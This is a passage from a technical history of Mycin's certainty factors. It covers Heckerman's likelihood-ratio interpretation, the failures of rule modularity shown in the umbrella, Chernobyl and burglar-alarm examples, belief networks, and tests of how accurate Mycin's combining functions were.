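Heckerman traces the trouble to an asymmetry in the definition, which measures supporting evidence against the distance from the current probability to 1 and contrary evidence against the distance to 0. Both distances change as evidence comes in, even when all the evidence points the same way. For example, if a hypothesis has a prior of 0.01, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises its probability to 0.5, so the finding's certainty factor is about 0.5. A second, conditionally independent finding with the same ratio raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, so its certainty factor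 is 0.98. The two findings are equally strong by Bayes' theorem, but their certainty factors differ because the 1975 definition depends on what was already known. A fixed number attached to a rule can't reflect that dependence.

### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Heckerman dropped the definition in the 1975 paper but kept its criteria as axioms. He added the requirement that a certainty factor and its negative should cancel, then looked for quantities built from prior and posterior probabilities that would satisfy all the axioms.

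One such quantity follows almost directly from the parallel function. For two positive certainty factors *x* and *y*, the function leaves (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), so the quantity 1 − CF multiplies from rule to rule. Likelihood ratios also multiply if the evidence is conditionally independent. A higher ratio should mean a higher certainty factor, so one can set 1 − CF equal to 1/λ. For contrary evidence 1 + CF multiplies, and one can set it equal to λ itself. This gives

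$$
CF = \begin{cases}
\dfrac{\lambda - 1}{\lambda} & \text{if } \lambda \ge 1 \\[2ex]
\lambda - 1 & \text{if } \lambda < 1
\end{cases}
$$

Likelihood ratios of 2 and 10 correspond to certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying the ratios gives 20, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 19/20, or 0.95. Mycin's function gives the same value, 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95.

Mixed evidence works too. Suppose *x* is positive, *y* is negative, and *x* is the larger in size. Their likelihood ratios are 1/(1 − *x*) and 1 + *y*, with the product (1 + *y*)/(1 − *x*). Converting this back to a certainty factor gives

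$$1 - \frac{1 - x}{1 + y} = \frac{x + y}{1 + y}$$

Since *y* is negative and has the smaller absolute value, 1 + *y* equals 1 − min(|*x*|, |*y*|), and the result is van Melle's formula. Van Melle had made the change for practical reasons, but on this reading Bayes' theorem requires it. In the example with a prior of 0.4, the prior odds are 2 to 3, the likelihood ratios are 10/3 and 1/2, and the posterior probability is 0.53 whichever piece of evidence is considered first.

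The two readings are closer than they look. Under the 1975 definition, a positive certainty factor is the proportional fall in the *probability* that the hypothesis is false. On Heckerman's reading it is the proportional fall in the *odds* against the hypothesis. These are nearly the same when the hypothesis is already probable and very different when it is rare. A certainty factor of 0.75, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4, has these effects:

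| Prior probability | Posterior under the 1975 definition | Posterior on Heckerman's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Heckerman's reading also explains how the certainty factors of rival organisms can add up to more than 1. Shortliffe noted in a 1976 memo that Mycin often broke the rule against this. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 for each of three rare organisms could raise the probability of each from 0.01 to 0.04. Their certainty factors would then add up to 2.25, but their probabilities would add up to only 0.12.

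### How much freedom the axioms leave

Heckerman (2013) gives a more general argument in *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, which dates from the 1980s. He assumes that a measure of change, together with the prior belief, fixes the posterior belief, and that two successive changes combine into one. Because grouping the evidence differently can't alter the result, a known theorem about such functions implies that the changes add up on some suitable scale. If the beliefs are probabilities and conditionally independent findings must have separate effects, the measure must be the likelihood ratio or an order-preserving rescaling of it. The physicist Richard Cox had argued for probability itself in a similar way in 1946.

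Many rescalings are possible. One of them, (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), also runs from −1 to 1, and its parallel function is

$$\frac{x + y}{1 + xy}$$

Richard Duda, one of the designers of PROSPECTOR, had already noticed that this function closely resembles Mycin's. The two give similar results for most values, and people's intuitions don't favour either one. *Managing Uncertainty in Rule Based Cognitive Models* (2013) describes a 1989 experiment by Shultz and colleagues, who taught people two rules with the same conclusion, varied the certainty of the evidence for each, and asked how certain the conclusion was. Of the five models they compared, Mycin's function and this one fitted the answers equally well.

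Petr Hájek, a mathematician in Prague, had worked out the algebra without using probability in *Combining functions for certainty degrees in consulting systems* (1985). Excluding 1 and −1, certainty factors form an ordered Abelian group. Combining them works like adding ordinary numbers. Order and grouping don't matter, 0 changes nothing, every value has an opposite that cancels it, and combining two values with the same third value never changes which is larger. The values 1 and −1 are excluded because they represent conclusive evidence, which no other value can cancel. Heckerman used this result to show that he had found all the probabilistic readings that the axioms allow.

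Hájek, Hájková and colleagues, in *The Expert System Shell EQUANT-PC*, write that probabilistic readings of certainty factors like these rest on unrealistic independence assumptions and have only heuristic value. They wanted users to look only at how a program ranks its conclusions and to distrust the numbers. They also cite a theorem that, for any given set of rules, replacing PROSPECTOR's combining function with another of this type has the same effect on the ranking as keeping it and changing the values on the rules. So there isn't much point in arguing about the function without also saying what the numbers on the rules mean.

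Their program let the user run one consultation with several sets of values for the same grades from −10 to 10. In an example about choosing settings for statistical software, one option ranked first with three of the five sets but fifth or lower with the other two. Three options that ranked last with three of the sets ranked second with another. Four of the five sets were random, which makes this a harsh test, but it shows that the ranking can also depend on the values assigned to the grades.

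### What the experts were asked

A certainty factor is meant to be a change in belief, whereas a posterior probability is a degree of belief. The 1975 paper made the two easy to confuse by observing that when the prior probability is close to 0, the certainty factor approximately equals the posterior probability. This is true of the 1975 definition, as the first row of the table shows. It was also convenient, because experts were often willing to state posterior probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* defends the approximation for identifying an organism, where there are many candidates and each has a low prior probability. But Mycin used the same model for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior probability of at least 0.5.

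In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, written in the 1980s, Horvitz and Heckerman (2014) report that Mycin's builders ended up collecting degrees of belief from their experts and combining them as if they were changes in belief. For early versions of the program, the builders asked how strongly the expert believed the hypothesis given the evidence.

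This can cause errors. Suppose 70% of positive cultures from some part of the body reflect a real infection, and the patient's blood group has no bearing on it. An expert who is asked how strongly to believe in an infection, given the blood group, can correctly answer 0.7, and can give the same answer for a second irrelevant fact. Mycin would combine the two answers into 0.91. But the probability is still 0.7, and each fact should have a certainty factor of 0 because it doesn't change that probability.

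With rare hypotheses, the error is in the opposite direction. In the earlier streptococcus example, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 21 raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7. The expert's answer would again be 0.7, while the 1975 definition gives 0.67 and Heckerman's interpretation gives 0.95. Two independent findings of this strength raise the probability to 0.98, but two rules with certainty factors of 0.7 combine to only 0.91.

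Horvitz and Heckerman also show that treating the number as a posterior probability is inconsistent with keeping rules modular. If a rule's number is the probability of the hypothesis and must stay the same whatever else is known, then no other evidence can affect that probability. They found the same mistake in INTERNIST-1, a large program for diagnosis in internal medicine. Its experts rated from 0 to 5 how strongly a finding should suggest a disease, and its designers compared this rating to a posterior probability. But the program added the ratings, which makes sense only if they measure changes in belief.

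Some of Mycin's certainty factors also reflected more than a change in probability. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* admits that a 0.2 could mean a modest but well-established increase in probability, or that the rule's author was only 20% sure there was any connection. The Mycin group also gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it often causes fatal infections and resists the common drugs. That is a reason to treat for *Pseudomonas* even when it is improbable, but a likelihood ratio cannot express it.

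Heckerman proposed two ways to question an expert more precisely. The first is to ask how often the finding occurs with the disease and how often without it, then divide the first frequency by the second. The second is to ask the expert to suppose that the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and estimate its probability after the finding. An answer of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, hence a likelihood ratio of 4 and a certainty factor of 0.75. The second method can give inaccurate answers because people tend to stay too close to the starting figure.

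Heckerman thought that measures of change could still be useful when a doctor enters information. For example, a doctor who has questioned a patient about drinking may be half convinced by the answer. The doctor's final probability reflects the doctor's prior as well as the conversation, and that prior may differ from the program's, so it is more accurate to enter the probabilities from before and after the conversation and let the program calculate the change.

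### Three or more possible organisms

The likelihood-ratio reading requires findings to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This can be reasonable with only two possibilities, because if the first is false, the second must be true. It is harder to justify with three or more, because the cases where the first is false are then a mixture of the other possibilities.

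Suppose an organism is equally likely to be A, B or C. Two findings are each present in 90% of A cases, 80% of B cases and 20% of C cases, and are independent given each organism. If the organism is not A, each finding has a probability of 0.5. Seeing the first finding makes B more likely than C, which raises the probability of the second from 0.5 to 0.68. The findings are therefore dependent given "not A", even though they are independent given each organism.

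Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, proved how restrictive the double requirement is. Suppose there are at least three hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and the findings are independent given each hypothesis and given its negation. Then for each hypothesis, at most one finding can change its probability. This result is a weaker form of a 1981 claim by Pednault, Zucker and Muresan that no finding could change the probability of any hypothesis. The philosopher Clark Glymour had refuted that claim with a counterexample.

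The proof first adds up the independence conditions over all the hypotheses. If there are three or more, the findings must then be independent in the population as a whole. But two findings that both bear on a hypothesis can't be independent in the whole population, for the same reason that fever and cough can't, so at least one of them must be irrelevant to that hypothesis. Adams's derivation assumed independence in the whole population from the start, so the same result follows even with two hypotheses if the findings must also be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

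Mycin regularly weighed several findings against more than two possible organisms, so its numbers could not be exact likelihood ratios for all of them. Its answers could still be fairly close. In the example, multiplying likelihood ratios gives A a probability of 0.62 when both findings are present, compared with the correct 0.54. Johnson's remedy is to keep assuming that findings are independent given each hypothesis, which is often a fair approximation, but not given its negation. That leads back to the "idiot Bayes" scheme that certainty factors were supposed to improve on. Heckerman notes that using the parallel function in effect requires a stronger independence assumption than idiot Bayes does.

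### Chains of rules

No reading of this kind makes Mycin's serial function exact. When the intermediate conclusion of a chain turns out to be false, Mycin passes on no evidence to the final hypothesis, which implies that the falsehood has no bearing on it. But if the intermediate conclusion's falsehood is equally probable with and without the hypothesis, so is its truth. The second rule then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is worthless. Any rule that carries weight when its evidence is true must carry at least a little weight in the opposite direction when its evidence is false. A probabilistic version therefore requires two numbers per rule. It also requires that the original evidence affect the hypothesis only through the intermediate conclusion.

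Heckerman worked out the correct function on these terms, and its results can be close to Mycin's or far from them. Suppose both links in a chain have a likelihood ratio of 4, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.75. Mycin multiplies the two factors and gets 0.56. If the intermediate conclusion is true in 80% of cases where the hypothesis holds and 20% of the others, the correct value is 0.53. If those figures are 8% and 2%, the second link still has a ratio of 4, but the correct value is only 0.15. The intermediate conclusion is then so rare that evidence with a ratio of 4 still leaves it improbable, so the evidence gives the hypothesis little support.

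## When does combining rules one at a time give the wrong answer?

Mycin's builders wanted to write a rule, give it a number and leave it unchanged as they wrote others. Heckerman, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, divides this modularity into two principles. The principle of locality lets a program that knows the evidence in a rule draw the conclusion regardless of what else it knows, and the principle of detachment lets it do so regardless of how it came to know the evidence.

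Both principles hold in logic. Someone who knows that two lines are parallel can conclude that they never meet. It doesn't matter whether they worked out from the angles that the lines are parallel or drew them that way, and nothing they learn about other lines will change the conclusion. A rule with a certainty factor of 1 works the same way.

In their 1980s paper *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) argue that researchers wrongly carried these habits over from logic to uncertain rules. Anyone could add or delete a Mycin rule without rewriting the others, and the program would still run, but the numbers on the other rules might no longer be right.

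Their companion paper, *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, gives an example with jelly beans. Jar 1 holds one white bean and one black, jar 2 holds two white, and jar 3 holds two black. A player gets one of the jars at random and draws beans from it at random, returning each bean before drawing the next. If the first bean is black, jar 2 is impossible and jar 3 is twice as likely as jar 1, but the probability of jar 1 is still 1/3. So the rule "if black, then jar 1" should have a certainty factor of 0. If the first bean is white and the second is black, only jar 1 can have produced both, so the same rule should have a certainty factor of 1.

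Rules can handle the jars if each condition mentions the earlier draw, but this takes six rules for two draws, when two rules ("if black" and "if white") should have been enough. Johnson's proof about three or more exclusive hypotheses implies that the problem is general.

*Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (Pearl, 1988) explains why uncertain rules behave differently from logical ones. A rule such as "smoke suggests fire" has more exceptions than anyone could list, so its author summarises them in a number. Logic can combine two rules by their wording alone because the wording contains everything that matters, but the wording of an uncertain rule leaves out its exceptions. If one number covers the exceptions to "if A then C" and another covers the exceptions to "if B then C", the two numbers don't determine how often C fails when A and B are both true, because the rules might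 fail on the same occasions or on different ones.

### Clancey's umbrella

The Mycin group knew about this by 1976. During the argument over Victor Yu's weak meningitis rules, Bill Clancey wrote a memo on what makes a rule modular, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints. Clancey admitted to having read Shortliffe's account of the matter several times over the previous year without appreciating it, until an example made it clear. The example is an imaginary program that decides whether to carry an umbrella, using three rules:

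- If the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
- If it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
- If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

Clancey believed each of these numbers taken singly. (Summers at Stanford are dry.) But the combinations came out like this:

| Evidence | Combined by Mycin's function | Clancey's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, summer and clouds | −0.71 | 0.5 |
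| Forecast and summer | −0.8 | 0.21 |
| Summer and clouds | −0.8 | no figure, but −0.8 is wrong |
| Forecast and clouds | 0.19 | no figure, but 0.19 is acceptable |

The memo prints the last result as −0.19, evidently a slip, since two positive certainty factors can't combine to a negative one.

On a cloudy summer day with a 20% chance of rain, the program would decide against an umbrella, but Clancey would probably take one. Clouds and such forecasts are common in winter and are weak evidence of rain. Clancey expected neither in summer, so he gave them far more weight then. Likelihood ratios show roughly how much more. A certainty factor of −0.9 divides the odds of rain by 10, and one of 0.5 doubles them. For the total to reach 0.5 in summer, the forecast and the clouds together must therefore multiply the odds by 20, whereas two rules of 0.1 multiply them by only about 1.2.

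Van Melle's revision of the combining function, about a year later, gives −0.88 for the three rules combined, which is even further from 0.5. No function of the three numbers could be reliable here, because the numbers don't capture how summer changes what clouds indicate.

Clancey drew a strict test from the example. Rules with the same conclusion are modular only if, for every combination of their conditions that could occur together, an expert who considers the combination as a whole arrives at the same number as the function. Ten rules have 1,013 combinations of two or more, too many to check in practice. Clancey also suggested a quicker check, in which two rules with the same certainty factor are each paired with the same third rule. If an expert would give the two pairs different numbers, the rules aren't modular.

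The exercise softened Clancey's objection to Yu's rules. The memo suggests that rules with very small numbers might be less likely than other rules to be fragments of a larger argument, because an author who saw that a finding mattered in combination with other findings would probably have given it a higher number.

Jan Aikins, another member of the project, had wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the program's performance. Yu answered that adding rules was easy but justifying them was harder. Yu thought an outsider could manage with the meningitis rules because they had definite guidelines, but that an outsider's new rule for blood infections would probably cause malfunctions. If Yu was right, anyone could add a rule to Mycin, but adding one safely required knowing the other rules. Heckerman and Horvitz point out that Buchanan and Shortliffe made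 a similar concession at the end of their own book, writing that many of Mycin's rules were not modular in this stronger sense.

### News reports with one source

The umbrella rules fail because of what else is known. Detachment fails when it matters where the evidence came from. The standard example is Max Henrion's, about the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, and *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (D'Ambrosio, 2013) quotes it in full. A listener hears a radio bulletin that the accident may already have killed several thousand people, and hardly believes it. Then other stations, television and the newspapers carry similar reports, and the listener starts to believe it. A couple of days later, the listener's belief drops again on learning that all the reports relied on the same wire-service story, which came from a single unconfirmed telephone interview from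 Moscow.

Suppose three rules each treat one of the reports as evidence for thousands of deaths, with a certainty factor of 0.7. Parallel combination gives 0.97, both before and after the discovery that the reports came from one interview. Adding the interview to the rules doesn't help. If a rule with a certainty factor of 1 leads from the interview to each report, the program finds three paths from the interview to the deaths, gets 0.7 along each, and combines them into 0.97, as though the reports came from interviews with three different people. Heckerman adds that when the sources are negatively correlated, parallel combination gives the evidence too little weight.

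Henrion remarked that none of the better-known systems for uncertain reasoning could tell independent sources from correlated ones. D'Ambrosio built a prototype that could. After one radio report, its belief that thousands had died was 0.7. When a newspaper report came in, the program assumed that the two reports were independent, raised its belief to 0.91, and recorded the assumption. When the reports turned out to share a source, it withdrew the assumption and went back to 0.7.

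Mycin's function would also have given 0.91 for the two reports, which was a reasonable first guess. But Mycin had no way to record that the figure depended on assuming the reports were independent, so it could not withdraw that assumption later.

### The cost of grouping evidence

Shortliffe's thesis on Mycin had offered a remedy, which Clancey's memo quotes. Rule authors were to group dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule and screen each new rule for improper interactions with existing ones. Under this policy, the rule format did not guarantee modularity, so the authors had to achieve it by choosing the right rules.

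One rule with an "or" in its condition could cover news reports from all the media. The program would then conclude 0.7, however many reports there were. This is correct if all the reports share a source, but too low if two newspapers sent their own reporters to Ukraine. The rule's author has to decide between these cases when writing the rule, probably years before any particular accident.

For the umbrella example, Clancey proposed new rules that covered the forecast and summer together, and the forecast, summer and clouds together. Clancey thought that rules with the same conclusion should ideally be mutually exclusive, so that no two could succeed in the same case. Parallel combination would then never be needed, so it couldn't cause errors.

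Making the rules for one conclusion mutually exclusive while still covering every case takes one rule for each combination of findings. Three yes-or-no findings require eight rules, and ten require 1,024. The same growth had discouraged the group from attempting a full Bayesian treatment. Grouping findings requires few rules when the dependence stays within a few pairs, as it may well have done in much of Mycin's domain, but it becomes impractical when many findings interact.

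### The burglar alarm, with certainty factors

In one common situation, separate rules go wrong with only a handful of propositions. Heckerman illustrates it with a story that began with Jin Kim and Judea Pearl in 1983. Mr Holmes's neighbour Dr Watson telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Watson is a practical joker, so this is only moderate evidence. Mrs Gibbons, another neighbour, drinks but is more reliable, and she reports the alarm too. Three rules cover the case so far:

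- If Watson calls, then the alarm is ringing (0.5).
- If Gibbons calls, then the alarm is ringing (0.9).
- If the alarm is ringing, then there is a burglary (0.99).

Parallel combination gives the alarm 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.95. Serial combination multiplies this by 0.99, and burglary gets 0.94.

Holmes remembers reading in the manual that earthquakes can set off the alarm. He turns on the radio and hears a report of an earthquake. This adds two rules, one from the newscast to an earthquake (0.9998) and one from an earthquake to the alarm (0.96). Heckerman also prints 0.95 for the second rule, but the result is the same to two decimal places. The newscast supports the alarm with a certainty factor of 0.9998 × 0.96, or 0.96. Combining that with the neighbours' 0.95 gives 0.998, and multiplying by 0.99 gives 0.99. So the news of an earthquake has raised the certainty factor of burglary from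 0.94 to 0.99.

The news should relieve Holmes. The earthquake makes it more probable that the alarm is really ringing, but it also explains the ringing without a burglar. The rules would go wrong even if neither neighbour had called. Applied to the newscast alone, they would raise the certainty that the alarm is ringing and, through that, give burglary a certainty factor of 0.95.

The rule from alarm to burglary works when Holmes learns about the alarm from his neighbours but not when he infers the alarm from an earthquake, so detachment fails. According to Heckerman, Pearl described the general pattern by distinguishing reasoning from effect to cause, such as from a call to an alarm, and reasoning from cause to effect, such as from an earthquake to an alarm. If belief in an event comes from one of its effects, it can safely be passed on to the event's causes. If it comes from one of the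 event's causes, it should not be passed on to another cause, and if the event has been observed, the other cause should become less probable. Drivers reason like this when a car won't start. They suspect a flat battery or an empty tank, and if the radio is dead as well, they stop suspecting the tank.

One possible repair is to add a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary, say at −0.7. If the other rules all stay, the total falls only to 0.96, which is still higher than before the newscast. If the new rule replaces the one from earthquake to alarm, the total falls to 0.80, which is at least in the right direction. But if Holmes hears the newscast before anybody calls, the new rule still counts against burglary at −0.7, although an earthquake is no evidence about burglars when there is no alarm to explain. The rule is valid only if there is some sign of the alarm, so locality fails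 as well.

Heckerman concludes that an accurate set of rules must cover every combination of observations. For a call from one neighbour and an earthquake report on the radio, Heckerman and Horvitz write four rules for burglary. A call without an earthquake report has a certainty factor of 0.8, a call with one has 0.1, and the two combinations without a call have small negative values. These rules give sensible answers, but they leave out the alarm and so don't show why the answers are sensible. They are also hard to extend. If Holmes realises that it is the first of April and that he played a trick on his neighbour a year ago, the number of rules doubles. If the radio is garbled and he has to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues.

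### The same case as a belief network

A belief network has a node for each uncertain variable, and arrows between the nodes. In Heckerman's network for Holmes, arrows run from burglary and from earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each neighbour's call, and from earthquake to the newscast. Each node has a small table of probabilities, one for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it:

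| Event | Circumstances | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | (no arrows in) | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | (no arrows in) | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | burglary and earthquake | 0.96 |
| Alarm | burglary only | 0.95 |
| Alarm | earthquake only | 0.2 |
| Alarm | neither | 0.01 |
| Watson calls | alarm / no alarm | 0.8 / 0.4 |
| Gibbons calls | alarm / no alarm | 0.4 / 0.04 |
| Newscast | earthquake / no earthquake | 0.9 / 0.0002 |

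The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. There is no arrow from burglary to Watson's call, so once Holmes knows whether the alarm is ringing, a burglary makes no further difference to whether Watson calls. If Holmes suspected Watson of being the burglar, he would have to add that arrow.

Together, the arrows and tables fix the probability of every possible combination of events. Writing *b*, *e*, *a*, *w*, *g* and *n* for the six variables in the table, that probability is

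$$p(b, e, a, w, g, n) = p(b)\,p(e)\,p(a \mid b, e)\,p(w \mid a)\,p(g \mid a)\,p(n \mid e)$$

Six yes-or-no variables have 64 combinations, so a complete description would normally take 63 separate numbers. This network needs 12.

The case is small enough to solve by hand. If the alarm is ringing, the chance that both neighbours call is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. If it isn't, the chance is 0.4 × 0.04, or 0.016. A burglary sets off the alarm about 95% of the time. Without a burglary, it rings about 1% of the time, since earthquakes are too rare to change that figure much. The chance of both calls is therefore

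$$0.95 \times 0.32 + 0.05 \times 0.016 = 0.305$$

if there is a burglary, and

$$0.01 \times 0.32 + 0.99 \times 0.016 = 0.019$$

if there isn't. The first figure is 16 times the second, so the calls multiply the odds of a burglary by 16 and raise its probability from 0.0001 to 0.0016. They also multiply the odds of the alarm by 0.32/0.016, or 20, which takes it from about 1% to 17%. Burglary remains improbable because burglaries are so rare here, and because false alarms and Watson's jokes are not.

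Now Holmes hears the newscast. The chance of an earthquake followed by a report of it is 0.0003 × 0.9, or 0.00027. The chance of a report with no earthquake is about 0.0002. Before taking the calls into account, the probability of an earthquake is therefore 0.00027/0.00047, or about 0.575. Without a burglary, the alarm now has a probability of

$$0.575 \times 0.2 + 0.425 \times 0.01 = 0.119$$

which is twelve times what it was. With a burglary, the figure hardly moves, from 0.95 to 0.956. Repeating the earlier calculation with these figures, the chance of both calls is 0.307 with a burglary and 0.052 without one. The ratio has fallen from 16 to 5.9, and the probability of a burglary is now about 0.0006. The alarm goes the other way. Its probability was 0.119 before the calls, and multiplying its odds by 20 gives 0.73.

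| What Holmes knows | Earthquake | Alarm | Burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Two calls | 0.0012 | 0.17 | 0.0016 |
| Newscast only | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
| Two calls and the newscast | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.0006 |

The newscast by itself doesn't change the probability of burglary, but it lowers that probability by almost two-thirds once the neighbours have called. Holmes stated only how each event depends on its immediate causes, and both results can be calculated from that without a separate rule for either.

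The earlier error arose only when the rules had to handle two causes of the same event. The certainty factors on the rules were correct. Watson is twice as likely to call if the alarm is ringing, and Gibbons ten times as likely. On Heckerman's reading, these ratios correspond to certainty factors of exactly 0.5 and 0.9. The 0.94 for burglary after the two calls was also right, since it corresponds to the correct ratio of 16. After the newscast, the correct value is 0.83, but the rules gave 0.99, which implies a ratio of about 83 and makes the odds of a burglary about fourteen times too high.

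A network can also handle the Chernobyl reports. One arrow runs from the deaths to the telephone interview, and another runs from the interview to each news report. Once the listener knows what was said in the interview, news reports that repeat it don't change the probability of the deaths.

### Judging effects from causes

All the arrows in Holmes's network run from cause to effect, but Mycin's rules mostly ran the other way. A program that chains rules together needs them to lead from what the doctor can observe to what the doctor wants to know. Mycin's format therefore made physicians supply numbers in the harder direction, since they are more comfortable judging how often a disease produces a symptom.

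In *A Backwards View for Assessment*, a paper from the 1980s, Shachter and Heckerman (2013) recommend separating the direction in which an expert builds a model from the direction in which a program uses it. They start with the example of a programmer who knows which bug a small program contains and can therefore say exactly what wrong output to expect. A programmer who sees only the wrong output can say only which bugs are probable, because several bugs may produce the same output.

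Shachter and Heckerman give a medical example with two diseases that arise independently. Congestive heart failure often enlarges the heart and makes the ankles swell with fluid. Nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease, also makes the ankles swell, and it puts protein in the urine, which makes the urine frothy. An expert who works from the diseases to the findings can think about one disease at a time, except for the swelling, which has two possible causes. Working from the findings to the diseases is much harder. If an x-ray shows an enlarged heart, heart failure becomes a good explanation for the swollen ankles, and kidney disease becomes less probable, even though the x-ray is of the heart. So the expert has to judge the probability of each disease for every combination of x-ray, ankles and urine, and also allow for how the two diseases depend on each other once the findings are known. Shachter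 and Heckerman call the reversed model "intolerably confusing to assess".

Judgements from cause to effect also stay accurate for longer, as in the earlier case of meningitis and a stiff neck. In Holmes's network, an earthquake has a 0.9 chance of being reported on the radio, and a radio report of an earthquake has a 0.57 chance of being true. If Holmes moved to a place with ten times as many earthquakes, the 0.9 could stay the same, but the 0.57 would have to rise to 0.93.

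With a network, however, the expert doesn't have to work in this direction. If Holmes preferred to state the probability of an earthquake given a newscast, and given no newscast, he could reverse that arrow and supply those numbers instead. Bayes' theorem converts one form into the other. Reversing an arrow can add new arrows, because each of the two nodes takes on the other's causes, but a computer can do this work. *Thinking Backward for Knowledge Acquisition* (1987), a magazine article by the same two researchers, proposes that the expert reason in the natural direction and the machine reverse the result.

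Not everyone finds the causal direction natural. In *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, which includes analyses of evidence from murder trials, Schum (2013) draws arrows from the evidence to the hypotheses, as the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore did. Colleagues have complained that these arrows point the wrong way. Schum replies that one thing can be relevant to another without causing it, and that Bayes' theorem works equally well in such cases.

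### What a network asks of its builder

The builder of a network has to choose the variables, the values each can take, the arrows between them and the numbers in the tables. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, describes doing this in the 1980s for root disorders of apple trees, with a plant pathologist who had advised orchard owners for ten years. The network had about 30 variables, at a time when decision analysts typically worked with fewer than eight. Drawing the first version of the graph took about a day of interviews.

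Each value then needed a precise definition, because an expert can't give a probability for something vague. "Temporary damage", for instance, came to mean a 25% loss of fruit this year. The pathologist usually described each chance in words first, such as "unlikely" or "a toss-up", and then picked an approximate number.

Independence also took work to establish. The pathologist at first linked records of cold spells both to cold damage in the orchard and to reports of cold damage in the region. But the damage and the reports were not independent given the records, because both depended on an unstated variable, whether the region had actually suffered cold damage. Once Henrion added that variable, the independence held. Henrion regards such failures as useful because they point to something the expert knows but hasn't yet mentioned. In a rule-based program the same dependence could go unnoticed,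 because no one has to think about it to use the combining function.

The tables can grow as fast as Mycin's grouped rules did. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Unlike the grouped rules, though, each table includes only a variable's direct causes, so a large network can still have small tables. When a variable has many direct causes, the builder can often use a shortcut that Pearl called the noisy OR. It assumes that each cause has its own chance of producing the effect, regardless of which other causes are present, so the effect is absent only if every cause fails to produce it.

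Henrion tried the noisy OR on late-season growth in the apple trees, which late pruning, late fertilising or a warm autumn can cause. The pathologist had already given the probability of growth for all eight combinations of these causes. It was 0.1 with none of them, 0.6 with only a warm autumn, 0.8 with only late pruning, and 0.9 with both of these. The noisy OR gives 0.91 for the last case, and needs only four of the eight numbers to calculate the rest. For damage to the root tissue, which had four levels and three possible causes, it cut the count from 54 numbers to 10, with very similar results. The noisy OR also assumes independence, but the builder chooses where to make that assumption and can check it against the expert's own figures.

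Rough numbers are often good enough, though not always. In one case, the weather made cold damage in the region 95% probable, but nobody had reported any. The pathologist thought there would be no reports only 2.5% of the time if the damage was real, which lowered the probability to 33%. If the pathologist had said 10%, the probability would have been 67%. Henrion notes that this sensitivity arises when two strong pieces of evidence conflict.

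Changing a network takes less work than changing a full set of grouped rules, but more than adding a rule to Mycin. To allow for April Fool's Day, Holmes adds a node for the date and an arrow from it to his neighbour's call. He must then give new probabilities for the call, with and without the alarm, on the first of April and on other days. The tables for the alarm, the earthquake, the burglary and the newscast stay the same. Heckerman and Horvitz call this a weaker form of modularity. The builder must consider how the new variable relates to all the old ones, but must redo the probabilities only where an arrow has changed.

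Even this weaker modularity has limits. *The Role of Calculi in Uncertain Reasoning* (Wellman and Heckerman, 2013) discusses a network fragment from NESTOR, a program for diagnosing the causes of high blood calcium, in which the prior probability of coma is 0.05. That is far too high for people in general. It may be right for patients whose doctors have already ordered calcium tests, but the program did not record which patients the figure applied to. Anyone combining NESTOR's knowledge with that of a program for a neighbouring field would have had no way to tell which of NESTOR's probabilities still held.

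## Did the numbers affect Mycin's recommendations?

Mycin prescribed drugs, so an error in a certainty factor did harm only if it changed which drugs Mycin chose. An error could do that by moving a condition across the 0.2 threshold, so that a rule succeeded when it should have failed, or the reverse. It could also change the list of organisms to treat. Mycin cut its list of candidates at the largest gap in their certainty factors, so an error that didn't move the gap did not change the list.

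### Simulated patients

In their 1975 paper, Shortliffe and Buchanan tested how closely the combining functions approximated exact certainty factors. They simulated several hundred patients, calculated the exact factors from known probabilities, and compared them with the functions' results. Most of the results were close. The worst errors occurred where pieces of evidence were strongly interrelated, as expected, because the functions ignore such relations.

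Wise (2013) reanalysed these data in a 1986 paper, *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, and got a less favourable result. A straight line fitted to the data shows that Mycin responded to evidence only about 51% as strongly as it should have. Both descriptions can be true, because when the correct change is small, making only half of it leaves a small error.

Wise mainly blames Mycin's use of the minimum certainty factor among a rule's conditions. Suppose a rule requires two conditions, one true of 95% of patients and the other of 1%. If a test proves the rare one, the probability that both hold rises to about 0.95. But the common condition still has a certainty factor of 0 because no evidence has changed belief in it. The minimum is therefore 0, and the rule fails.

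Parallel combination was the only operation that consistently erred towards too strong a response. Wise conjectures that the other operations outweighed it in the 1975 data, and suggests that anyone improving Mycin should have started with them, even though parallel combination was more intellectually interesting.

### The blinded evaluation

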